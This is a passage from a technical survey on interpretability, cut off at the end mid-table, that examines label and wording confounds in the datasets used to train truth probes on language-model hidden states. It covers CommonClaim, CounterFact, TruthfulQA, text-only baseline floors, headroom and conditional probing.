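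If each true sentence has its false partner, each firm's name appears equally often in true and false sentences, but countries and industries may not. If 40% of the firms were American and no other country had a large share, about 63% of the sentences that placed a headquarters in the United States would be true. Sentences that named a common industry, such as banking, would also be true more often than false. The actual figures are unknown.

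### CommonClaim: a language model's claims, labelled by people

CommonClaim comes from *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, a paper on red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. To study false claims, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected statements from a version of GPT-3, using prompts such as "A weird fact:" and "A general-knowledge fact:". They removed text that did not look like a factual claim and sentences that contained pronouns or numbers. To increase variety, they grouped the remaining statements by similarity and sampled from every group. This spread the statements over many subjects but did not balance the labels within each subject.

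Two people labelled each of the 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. They agreed on 60.5%. On 27.7%, one chose "neither" and the other chose true or false, and on 11.7%, one chose true and the other chose false.

Marks and Tegmark kept the statements that both people had called true or both had called false. They then removed true statements until there were as many true statements as false ones, which left 4,450 in total. The percentages that Casper and colleagues report imply that both people called about 8,600 statements true. Only 2,225 of these remain, so about three-quarters were removed.

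This step balances the dataset as a whole but not its topics. Before it, about 79% of the agreed statements were true. If Marks and Tegmark removed true statements at random, a topic with that share would end up evenly split, but other topics would not:

| Share of true statements in a topic before balancing | Share after balancing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 70% |
| 79% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% |

The share of true statements in each topic is unknown. It could easily vary, since GPT-3 may have made more mistakes about some subjects than others, and false statements were not paired with true ones on the same subject. The people and places in true statements may also be better known than those in false ones, because GPT-3 may have made more mistakes about obscure ones.

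The wording could vary with the label too. One published true statement calls bees "really important to humans and the environment", while a false one compares human babies to turtles. If GPT-3's true statements were usually bland and its false ones strange, a probe could use that difference to tell them apart. The prompts might have made this worse, because requests for weird facts could lead to more errors than requests for general knowledge. The share of true statements for each prompt is unknown.

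The labels are also less reliable. Casper and colleagues asked the annotators to consider what a typical person would know, so a true but surprising claim could be labeled "false". *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the 4,450 statements as ambiguous, malformed or controversial. It reports that when seven full-precision chat models judged them, the models' answers matched the labels 75% to 87% of the time, compared with 95% to 99% for simple affirmative statements on six topics. Some of this gap may be due to the models' limited knowledge. But if some of it comes from bad labels, even a perfect truth probe would score below 100%, and there is less room to improve on a text-only baseline than there appears to be.

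### CounterFact: true and false endings for the same sentence

CounterFact, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), is a dataset for testing methods that change individual facts in a model. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), it has 21,919 records. Each contains a subject, a relation, the correct object and a false alternative. For "Paris is located in", the correct object is "France". As *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, the false alternative is the answer the model should give after a successful edit. It was not meant to balance a dataset for probes.

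Marks and Tegmark kept the records that formed complete sentences and used the true and false versions of each, which gave 31,960 statements. Bürger and colleagues report 31,964. By either count, about 73% of the records remain. In a typical pair, the true statement is that Michel Denisot, a French journalist, spoke French, and the false one is that he spoke Russian.

Every subject and every relation in CounterFact therefore has as many true statements as false ones. CounterFact covers far more subjects than the curated datasets do, but a classifier given only the subject or the relation would still be right only half the time. CommonClaim is not balanced in this way.

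Any word cue would have to come from the objects, and it is unknown how often each object appears in true and false statements. If "French" were the correct answer in 300 records and the false alternative in 100, statements ending in "French" would be true 75% of the time. Large imbalances are probably rare, since Garg's text classifier was only 53% accurate on the whole dataset.

### What each dataset balances

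| Dataset | Statements | Source of false statements | Balanced | Not balanced, or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False, five topics from tables | 5,472 | Value from another row | Subjects and templates | Common values; exact word counts |
| True-False, scientific facts | 612 | Opposites from ChatGPT | Broad topics, roughly | Words that reverse a fact |
| Cities | 1,496 | Wrong country, drawn by frequency | Cities; countries, nearly | Familiarity of the city–country pair |
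| Translations | 354 | Random English word | English words, on average | Spanish words; matching grammar and spelling |
| Larger than, smaller than | 1,980 each | All ordered pairs | Number words | Number words by position |
| Negated cities, negated translations | 1,496 and 354 | "Not" added to true statements | As in the originals | As in the originals |
| Cities joined by "and" or "or" | 1,500 each | Independent draws of city statements | Overall label | Repeated components |
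| Companies | 1,200 | Value from another row | Firms | Countries and industries |
| CommonClaim | 4,450 | GPT-3's errors, as judged by people | Overall label | Words, topics and entities |
| CounterFact | 31,960 | False alternative in each record | Subjects and relations | Objects |

### The case against rigid templates

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues argue that True-False's fixed templates reduce linguistic variety and cause the probe to overfit. They also object that the sentences differ from what a language model would write itself, that a model can't judge facts it never encountered, and that some templates have many more possible answers than others. For example, an animal can belong to only a few classes, but there are more than a hundred atomic numbers.

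A fixed template helps rule out confounds because it leaves fewer words that could differ between true and false statements. It is a drawback if the probe is meant to work on ordinary text, since a probe trained on a single sentence pattern may depend on that pattern, and a test on the same pattern would not reveal this. CommonClaim has the variety that True-False lacks, but that variety makes it much harder to tell what a probe trained on CommonClaim has learned.

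The number of possible answers also affects confounding. When there are few, one is more likely to dominate, and drawing false values by frequency then leaves that answer with many more true statements than false ones. Servedio and colleagues responded by rebuilding the dataset with false statements to which a language model assigns about the same probability as the true ones.

### What changes when datasets are pooled

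Researchers often train a probe on several datasets at once so that it cannot rely on one template. If half the statements in every dataset are true, the template words don't predict the label. If the share of true statements differs between datasets, the template words do predict it, and balancing the pool as a whole can unbalance a dataset that was half true. Suppose a researcher combines 1,000 city statements, half of them true, with 1,000 statements about inventors, 70% of them true. To even out the labels, the researcher removes 400 true statements at random. About 40% of the remaining city statements are then true, compared with 61% of the inventor statements. The word "city" now predicts falsehood, which it didn't before. Balancing each dataset before combining them avoids this.

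Pooling also does not remove a cue that several datasets share. Countries appear as answers in the True-False sentences about cities, company headquarters, and where inventors lived. If the United States were the most common answer for both companies and inventors, statements that mention it would be mostly true in both topics. A probe that learned this from statements about companies would do better than chance on those about inventors, so a test on a held-out topic would not expose the cue.

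Bürger and colleagues train on equal numbers of statements from each dataset, which stops a large one from dominating. They also estimate the average hidden state of each dataset separately, so that differences between topics do not get mixed up with truth. This works best when each dataset is half true. In a simplified version of their model, a hidden state is a topic average $\mu$ plus $t$ for a true statement or minus $t$ for a false one. If a fraction $q$ of the statements are true, the measured average is

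$$\mu+(2q-1)\,t.$$

When a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, its mean is $\mu$. With 80% true statements, the mean is $\mu+0.6\,t$, and subtracting it moves every statement in that dataset towards the "false" side. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove cues within a dataset, such as a country that is usually the right answer.

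## Classifiers that see only the text

Researchers can calculate how well a dataset's words predict its labels only if the statements follow a simple template. For other datasets, they have to measure it by training a classifier on the same statements and labels as the probe, but with features of the text as input instead of hidden states. Garg calls the accuracy of this text-only baseline the floor.

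### How the baseline works

Garg's n-grams are single words, pairs of adjacent words, and runs of two to four characters. "Spain" contains nine character runs, from "Sp" to "pain". Character runs let a classifier apply what it has learned about one word to others with a similar spelling, such as "Pakistan" and "Uzbekistan", which both contain "stan".

Each n-gram then gets a TF-IDF weight (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which is high if the n-gram is frequent in the statement but rare in the dataset. In its basic form, the weight of n-gram $g$ in statement $d$ is

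$$w_{g,d}=f_{g,d}\,\ln\frac{N}{n_g},$$

where $f_{g,d}$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in $d$, $N$ is the number of training statements and $n_g$ is the number of them that contain $g$. In 1,000 statements about cities, the word "city" occurs every time, so its weight is $\ln 1=0$. If "Peru" occurs in ten of them, its weight is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Popular software adds a constant so that universal words keep a small weight. The formula does not use the labels. It only stops the words of the template from drowning out the names.

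Each statement is now a long list of weights, most of them zero. Garg trains four classifiers on these lists: a linear one, a small neural network and two versions of gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The linear classifier uses the full list, while the others use a version compressed to 1,024 numbers. Garg picks the classifier that does best on a held-back part of the training data and scores it once on the test statements. Picking the one with the highest test accuracy would make the floor too high.

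*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, explains why such a simple classifier suits this task. A linear classifier gives each n-gram a single weight, so a researcher can list the most influential words, delete them and measure how far accuracy falls. And if a classifier this simple scores near the maximum, a high score on the dataset doesn't require sophisticated inference. However, such a classifier ignores word order beyond short runs and can't apply what it has learned about "doctor" to "physician".

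### Floors for the standard datasets

Garg measured the floor for each of Marks and Tegmark's true/false datasets, splitting the statements randomly into training and test sets. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, or 0.51 for the two translation datasets.

| Dataset | Floor | 95% interval | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 | 0.46 |
| Negated cities | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.45 |
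| Translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 | 0.65 |
| Negated translations | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.56 |
| Larger than | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.99 |
| Smaller than | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.97 |
| Cities joined by "and" | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.54 |
| Cities joined by "or" | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 | 0.53 |
| Companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.43 |
| CommonClaim | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 | 0.62 |
| CounterFact | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.50 |

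The number comparisons stand out because the order of the number words determines their truth. Garg concludes that probes trained and tested on these two datasets show little beyond what is already in the text.

A classifier that sees only the text reaches 62% accuracy on CommonClaim, the highest among the datasets that require factual knowledge and have enough statements for a precise estimate. So 12 of the percentage points by which a probe beats guessing on CommonClaim can be obtained without a language model. The dataset does not balance words, topics or names, and the accuracy alone does not show which of them the classifier used.

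The floor of 65% for translations is much less certain. The intervals in the table are consistent with test sets of about a fifth of each dataset, which would be only about 70 statements here. The negated version contains the same word pairs with "not" added and the labels reversed, so any cue in the word pairs should help equally with both versions. But the linear classifier scored 65% on the original and 56% on the negated version. That gap could easily be chance, and the average of about 60% is probably a better estimate.

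The mismatched grammar of some false translations could account for much of that. A linear classifier can't detect every mismatch, because that would be another exclusive-or problem, but it can label a translation false when the Spanish word is a verb and the translation isn't. If a fifth of the words were verbs, this rule alone would be 58% accurate.

CounterFact has enough statements to make the estimate precise, so the three points above chance are probably real. Only gradient boosting, which can use combinations of n-grams, achieved this gain, while the linear classifier did no better than chance.

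Some of these floors are probably too low. In the city, company and CounterFact datasets, most statements have a partner with the same subject and the opposite label. A random split usually separates the partners, which lowers accuracy and would explain why the linear classifier got only 43% on companies.

### Headroom

The same probe accuracy means different things on datasets with different floors. Garg therefore reports how much of the available room above the floor a probe uses. The highest attainable accuracy is the ceiling, and the gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

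$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Suppose a probe labels 75% of CommonClaim correctly and the ceiling is 100%. Then

$$U=\frac{0.75-0.62}{1-0.62}=\frac{0.13}{0.38}\approx0.34.$$

The probe appears to cover half of the distance to a perfect score when measured from chance, but it covers about a third when measured from the floor. The floor's uncertainty interval of 0.59 to 0.65 gives values of $U$ from 0.39 down to 0.29. A probe with the same accuracy on CounterFact would recover 47% of the headroom.

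$U$ is of little use when the floor is close to the ceiling. On the larger-than dataset, the headroom is one percentage point, or about four test statements, so a perfect probe would have a $U$ of 1 and a probe that got eight statements wrong would have a $U$ of about $-1$. Published probes for the education of a language model's user had the same problem. One was 93% accurate against a floor of 97%, which gave it a $U$ of $-1.17$. Garg compares the raw accuracies in such cases.

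Garg defines the floor as the best possible prediction from restricted information and the ceiling as the best possible prediction from all the information available. The definition of the floor has to change for truth datasets because the n-grams of a short statement nearly always determine the whole statement. The restriction must instead apply to what a classifier can learn. The floor is then the accuracy that a particular set of classifiers can reach from the probe's own training labels, and the headroom is what a language model could add through its knowledge or computation.

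This comparison can support a published claim or undermine it, as results on place names show. Earlier researchers trained linear probes to read the coordinates of named places from Llama 2 models, and Garg computed a floor from the spelling of the names. Both were scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that a prediction accounts for. For places around the world, the floor was 0.61 and the probes scored 0.88 and 0.91, recovering at least 70% of the headroom. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33. The 7-billion-parameter model's probe scored only 0.22, and the 70-billion-parameter model's scored 0.36, which is within the floor's margin of error. Names that contain a borough or a street number could account for that much of the variation.

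For truth, Garg compares published probes with the floor only on transfer tests, where the training and test statements come from different datasets and wording helps less.

### What a floor can miss

The floor depends on which features the researcher gives the baseline. Garg shows this with a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour during play. A linear probe labels each square as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. A baseline that uses only the square's position and the number of moves so far sets the floor at 62%, and the probe recovers a third of the headroom between that floor and perfect accuracy. Adding which player placed the disc on that square raises the floor to 80%, above the probe's accuracy. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines when no single one is clearly right.

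A truth dataset can have the same problem. A floor near 50% shows only that the classifiers a researcher tried found no usable cue. Other classifiers might find one, and training on more statements could also raise the floor, particularly for the translations. A floor that is too low makes $U$ too high.

Assuming a ceiling of 100% has the opposite effect. If CommonClaim's unreliable labels put the real ceiling at 90%, the probe with 75% accuracy would have recovered 46% of the headroom instead of 34%. Garg treats the values of $U$ for published probes as approximate because the two errors push in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown.

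Even an accurate floor accounts only for cues that a text classifier can learn. The 46% score on the city statements does not rule out a probe that relies on how familiar the city–country pair is from the model's training text.

An n-gram classifier can also miss topical confounds. If most of CommonClaim's statements about medicine were true, the classifier could use that pattern only for test statements that share medical words with the training statements, while a probe might also detect the subject from words that don't appear in training. The floor of 62% may therefore understate the accuracy a probe could reach from subject matter alone.

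*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares how well a TF-IDF classifier and a probe detect high-stakes conversations, rather than true statements. Both were trained on synthetic conversations, and the TF-IDF classifier did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's success, but shared subject matter still could, because hidden states can represent a subject even when the words change.

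### Negation, hedging and length in TruthfulQA

N-grams only indirectly capture cues that are properties of the whole text, such as its length. These cues matter in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Researchers use it to test language models and to train and compare probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for instance, uses it as the truthfulness dataset in a comparison of probe designs.

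The current version pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reduced each answer to six numbers:

- how many negation words it contains;
- whether it begins with a negation;
- the rate of hedging words;
- its number of words;
- the average length of its words;
- the share of its words that are distinct.

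Their classifier saw only the six numbers for each answer, not the question. They kept both answers to each question in the same part of the data, which avoids the problem with partners described above. Logistic regression on the six numbers reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715.

Most of this came from negation. Without the count of negation words, accuracy fell to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one point. This is probably because the questions target common misconceptions. A correct answer to "Do goldfish forget everything within seconds?" would begin with "No", while the misconception would be stated without negation. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate in such answers. Negation is still a confound for a truth probe, because outside a list of misconceptions a negated statement is no more likely to be true than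 any other.

The same six features worked even better on some datasets of fabricated answers. In HaluEval QA, where fabricated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, the features reached an AUROC of 0.973. HaluBench, a later benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval QA with the original labels, so it contains the same length cue. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, the AUROC was 0.821, and length alone gave 0.710. The features were nearly useless on some other datasets, such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the AUROC was 0.525.

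To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues remove the pairs of answers that contribute most to the cue. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $\Delta_{i,f}$ be the correct answer's value minus the incorrect answer's value, in standard deviations, and let $\beta_f$ be the classifier's weight for that feature. The score of the pair is

$$b_i=\sum_{f\in F_i}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|,$$

where $F_i$ contains the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. A pair scores high if its correct answer has several negations and its incorrect answer has none. The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats this until the AUROC is at most 0.53. Some early removals turn out to be unnecessary, so it then puts back any pair that doesn't raise the AUROC above the limit.

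This left 476 pairs, on which the six features gave 52.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.528. Random subsets of the same size had an average AUROC of 0.715. AFLite, an older method that removes whatever a classifier on neural-network text vectors finds easiest, left an AUROC of 0.603. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which stops only when this measure is low enough. The result also doesn't show whether cues outside the six features remain, as Namjoo and colleagues point out.

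Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether classifiers on model representations pick up these cues. They trained logistic regression on the vectors that nine fixed-weight pretrained models produced for TruthfulQA answers, which is close to the standard recipe for a truth probe. They trained each classifier on the full dataset, on random subsets of 476 pairs, and on the cleaned set. They then tested it on two new sets of 131 pairs, which a language model wrote and people checked. In one set, the false answers had the negation, hedging and length typical of true TruthfulQA answers, while the true answers were short, plain assertions. The other set had naturally written answers to factual questions. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the classifier chose the true answer, so guessing gives 50%.

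| Input to the classifier | Reversed cues: full set | Reversed cues: random 476 | Reversed cues: cleaned 476 | Natural: full set | Natural: cleaned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27 | 24 | 45 | 63 | 61 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 43 | 40 | 63 | 64 | 62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44 | 33 | 58 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59 | 49 | 57 | 61 | 59 |
| Six features only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 68 |

With Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier trained on the full dataset chose the false answer in almost three-quarters of the reversed pairs. If it had simply been unable to recognise truth, it would have scored near 50%, so it must have relied on something that favoured the false answers. Cleaning the training data significantly raised accuracy on the reversed pairs for five of the nine models. The random subsets show that the smaller size of the cleaned set did not cause this improvement. These results are stronger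 evidence than a floor because they concern what the classifier relied on, not only what was available to it.

Cleaning made no significant difference on the natural pairs for any of the nine models. After training on the full dataset, the models' accuracy on these pairs was between 53% and 68%, and the six features alone reached 60%. Many of these classifiers therefore detected truth poorly even when the cues had not been reversed.

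The last row of the table also shows that cleaning does not fully remove a cue. The six-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong after training on the cleaned set. Presumably, a trace of the old pattern was enough to give its weights the wrong direction, and the pattern is so exaggerated in the reversed pairs that this direction determines every answer.

A more powerful text classifier can do much better on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy could come from subtler cues in the wording, and some from knowledge, since a well-informed reader can often tell that an answer is false without the question. A language-model baseline cannot separate the two, so its accuracy doesn't show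 how well a classifier could do from wording alone.

### When words beat hidden states

For some targets, a text classifier does better than a probe. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained probes to predict the strength of evidence for medical claims, using 20,611 claims in four grades from high to very low. Across 22 openly released models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the probes' median AUROC was 0.718. A TF-IDF classifier reached 0.789, higher than the probe for any of the models.

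A probe can perform worse than a text classifier and still capture information that the text classifier misses. To test for this, Tayebi Arasteh gave a third classifier both the hidden states and the text classifier's score. This combined classifier did worse than the text classifier alone, by 0.056 on average, and the hidden states did not help in any of the 22 models.

An ideal classifier would ignore extra information that didn't help, so the drop suggests that this one fitted noise in the hidden states. A more careful combination might have produced a small gain. But other checks also favor the text classifier. When Tayebi Arasteh compared pairs of claims with different grades, the probe ordered them correctly eight to nine percentage points less often than the text classifier did. This held for every model, whether the two claims had similar or different wording.

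The text classifier could use each source's vocabulary as a cue to the grade. Nearly all claims with a very low grade came from one database of trial reports, while those with a high grade came mainly from public-health recommendations and a list of overturned medical practices. Within a single source, the median AUROC of the probes fell to 0.599. Larger models did no better than small ones, and the best result came from the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B. If the probes had been detecting medical knowledge, the larger models should have had an advantage.

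This does not carry over directly to truth, because a well-supported claim can be false. The data include 395 practices that seemed well founded until a randomised trial overturned them. Tayebi Arasteh measured how closely the two properties are linked inside the models. In the collected claims, the direction a linear model had learned for evidence grade also separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.842. In a subset with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, the AUROC fell to 0.504. A researcher with only the original collection could have mistaken a detector of evidence grade for a truth probe.

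In the balanced subset, the low-grade claims came mostly from a different source than the high-grade ones, and a probe could tell the grades apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The "grade" direction may therefore partly reflect the source. That would weaken the conclusion that models represent evidence strength separately from truth, but the direction would still be an example of a non-truth cue that looks like truth in an unbalanced dataset.

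Researchers can also control for wording in true/false datasets in a way they can't when claims are graded by strength of evidence. Swapping one name can make a true statement false, as in the city dataset, but no single-word change to a medical claim reliably changes its grade, because the grade depends on the studies behind the claim. Tayebi Arasteh looked for nearly identical claims with different grades, on which a bag-of-words classifier would have performed at chance, and found almost none.

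## Input embeddings, early layers and small models

A probe on hidden states has an advantage over a TF-IDF classifier even if both use only the words, because the language model's training gives words with related meanings similar vectors. A probe's higher accuracy may therefore come from better word vectors and not from anything the model has computed about the statement. To separate these explanations, researchers can train a baseline probe on the model's input embeddings or early layers, which encode the words but reflect little or none of the later computation.

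### Averaged input embeddings

The simplest baseline of this kind averages the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. Write $E[t]$ for the input embedding of token $t$. For a statement with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E[t_i]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w\cdot E[t_i]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(t_i),\qquad s(t)=w\cdot E[t].$$

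Each token $t$ contributes the same number, $s(t)$, wherever it occurs in the statement, so the probe is a bag-of-words classifier with tokens in place of words. Dividing by $n$ makes little difference, because the average exceeds a threshold $b$ exactly when the token weights $s(t_i)-b$ add up to more than zero.

Some models, such as GPT-2, add a position vector $P_i$ to the embedding of the $i$-th token. This doesn't restore the word order. The average becomes

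$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E[t_i]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i,$$

and the second term is the same for every statement of length $n$. It reveals how long the statement is but not which word came first. Llama models add no position vectors at this stage, because they bring in position during the attention step. A more flexible classifier wouldn't help either, since two statements with the same tokens in a different order give it exactly the same input.

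A linear probe on averaged input embeddings gives each token a weight, as a word-count classifier does, but its weights are more constrained because they all come from the same vector $w$. In a dataset with a few hundred different tokens and embeddings of several thousand numbers, $w$ can usually still give each token any weight. The constraint matters for tokens that are missing from the training statements. If "Peru" and "Bolivia" have similar embeddings, a probe that has learned a weight for "Peru" will give "Bolivia" a similar one. Averaged embeddings should therefore detect topical confounds that n-grams miss. They may also reflect how common a token was in the model's training text, which word counts from the dataset cannot.

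The limits on additive scores still apply, so the probe should score about 50% or lower on held-out city statements. The number comparisons are easier because most tokenizers keep capital letters, which is enough for the probe to reach 91% accuracy on the larger-than statements before the model has compared any numbers.

### The embedding of the last token

A truth probe reads the hidden state of one token. If that token is a full stop, its input embedding is a worthless baseline, though comparing the same token may seem fairer. Every full stop has the same input embedding, so a probe trained on it gives every statement the same label and scores 50% on a balanced dataset.

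A plot of accuracy by layer can be misleading when the probe reads the vector at the full stop that ends each statement. The curve starts at 50% because the full stop's input embedding contains no information about which words came before it. It would start there even if every true statement contained the word "indeed", so the 50% isn't evidence that the wording doesn't reveal the label. The first attention step can copy information from all the earlier words into the full stop's vector, so the early rise in accuracy may show only that this information has become available to the probe.

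The last word is slightly more informative. In the city statements, it is the country name or the final piece of it, and Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in a way that keeps the statements about each country close to half true and half false. In the larger-than statements, a classifier that saw the whole second number could reach 76% accuracy by answering "true" whenever that number was below seventy-five. If the tokenizer splits numbers at the hyphen, the last token is only the units word. The share of true statements then runs from 59% for "one" to 41% for "nine", and the best possible accuracy from that token alone is 55%.

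These figures follow from how the datasets were built, and they are calculations rather than measurements:

| Input to the probe | What differs between statements | Cities | Larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the full stop | Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Embedding of the last word's final token | Country; units word of the second number | About 50% | Up to 55% |
| Average of all embeddings | All tokens, without their order | About 50% or lower | Up to 91% |

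### What a hidden state adds to the words

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from the probe's can hide information in the hidden state. Suppose a telltale word settles the label of 600 statements out of 1,000 and gives no help with the other 400. A baseline that uses the word gets the 600 right and half of the rest right by guessing, for 80%. If the hidden state encodes the answer for only the other 400, a probe on it gets those 400 right and half of the rest right by guessing, for 70%. The difference is $-10$ points, although the hidden state contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

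Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a comparison that avoids this. They train one probe on the baseline vector $B$ joined to the hidden state $h$, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The result is the difference in performance:

$$\text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

In the example, the joint probe gets everything right, and the hidden state receives credit for the 20 points it adds.

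The method has a basis in information theory. Choose a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and let $L(R)$ be the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve when predicting the label from the input $R$. The usable information that $h$ adds is

$$L(B)-L([B;h]).$$

Restricting the classifier to a particular family is essential because an unlimited classifier could recover from the text anything the model computes from it, just as it could read an encrypted document by breaking the code. A hidden state is useful because it makes some property accessible to a simple classifier.

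Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on four properties of words and on the sentiment of sentences, with input embeddings as the baseline. For coarse parts of speech in ELMo, subtracting the baseline's result from each layer's gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent drop between layers came from information that the input embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa's later layers, the only information about parts of speech that faded was the part available from the word itself. For sentiment, where they averaged the vectors of all the words, conditioning made almost no difference.

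Truth was not among the five properties. To apply the method to a truth probe, a researcher could use the averaged embeddings as $B$ and the full stop's hidden state as $h$. A gain over the baseline would show that the hidden state contains something that weights on single tokens do not provide. That might be truth, but it might also be the order of two numbers or the fact that two names often appear together. The joint probe also has twice as many inputs as the baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, it would have 8,192 inputs and fewer than 1,500 city statements to learn from, so it could easily fit noise and score below the baseline, as Tayebi Arasteh's combined classifier did on medical evidence.

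### Models with random weights

Another baseline uses the same architecture with random weights. The researcher runs the statements through this network and trains the usual probe on its activations. The network hasn't learned any geography, but different tokens still produce different vectors, and attention still mixes them into the final token's vector. If the probe does as well as it did on the trained model, it can reach that accuracy without anything the model learned.

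This baseline can use the same position as the real probe and may retain some information about word order. But its random embeddings give related words unrelated vectors, so it detects topics less well than the averaged embeddings of a trained model.

An untrained network with random weights can score above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for individual coordinates of hidden states that respond to meaningful groups of tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average score was 0.801 in a trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 in an untrained copy. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.844 and 0.679. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers.

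In other tasks the baseline falls to chance. *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) studies probes that predict which facts a model will leave out when it turns structured facts into prose. With random weights in the encoder, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 0.49 over five runs. The paper concludes that its probes did not depend on word identity alone. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because random layers can also scramble a word cue until a small classifier can no longer find it, so a low score rules out only cues that survive the scrambling.

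### Clusters in the LLaMA-2 plots

Marks and Tegmark suspected that how much a probe depends on surface features varies with model size. Their evidence comes partly from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, without using the labels. They plotted the larger-than and smaller-than statements together for three LLaMA-2 models, using the hidden state at the end of each statement.

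In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by features such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in both datasets, but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated along the same direction in both datasets.

The 13-billion result looks like progress towards truth, but a simpler feature could produce it. Suppose each hidden state is again a sum of truth ($t=\pm1$) and a cue, where the cue $d$ is $+1$ if the first number is larger and $-1$ if it is smaller:

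$$h=t\,\theta_t+d\,\theta_d+\text{noise}.$$

In the larger-than dataset, $d=t$, so the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is $2(\theta_t+\theta_d)$. In the smaller-than dataset, $d=-t$, and the difference is $2(\theta_t-\theta_d)$. If the model had no truth direction, the two differences would be exactly opposite. The plot for the 13-billion-parameter model is therefore what we would expect if its hidden states mainly encoded which number was larger. Such an encoding can't explain the shared direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

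Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that small models represent surface features of a statement and that larger ones also represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. They suggest that a model in between might represent something like "close association", which links Beijing with China. Their evidence is the plots, the better transfer of probes in larger models, and a similar progression from early to late layers within a single model.

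The plots are weak evidence that a small model lacks a truth direction. Principal component analysis shows the largest sources of variation, and a truth direction could account for too little variation to appear in the top two components but still be easy for a trained probe to find. The grouping by "eighty" also appears when the two number datasets share a plot, but when plotted separately, they look much the same in the 7-billion-parameter model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that Llama-2-7B may represent truth separately for each topic, with little consistency between topics.

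Surface clusters also depend on which token the researcher reads, as the "China" clusters over the last word showed. Three models from one family can't show where the change happens, or whether it depends on parameter count or training. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their results may not hold for other families.

### Early layers

In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false city statements and the direction that did so for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues traced this change layer by layer in newer instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B).

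They trained a probe on ordinary city statements at each layer and tested it on negated ones, such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was almost perfect on ordinary statements from layer 8 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Accuracy on ordinary statements alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 8.

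To explain the reversal, they used two directions defined by Bürger and colleagues. One separates true from false statements regardless of negation. The other separates them in affirmative statements and gives the opposite answer in negated ones. They measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states each direction accounted for:

| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B | Same for negated statements | Reversed for negated statements |
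|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.09 | About 0.38 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |

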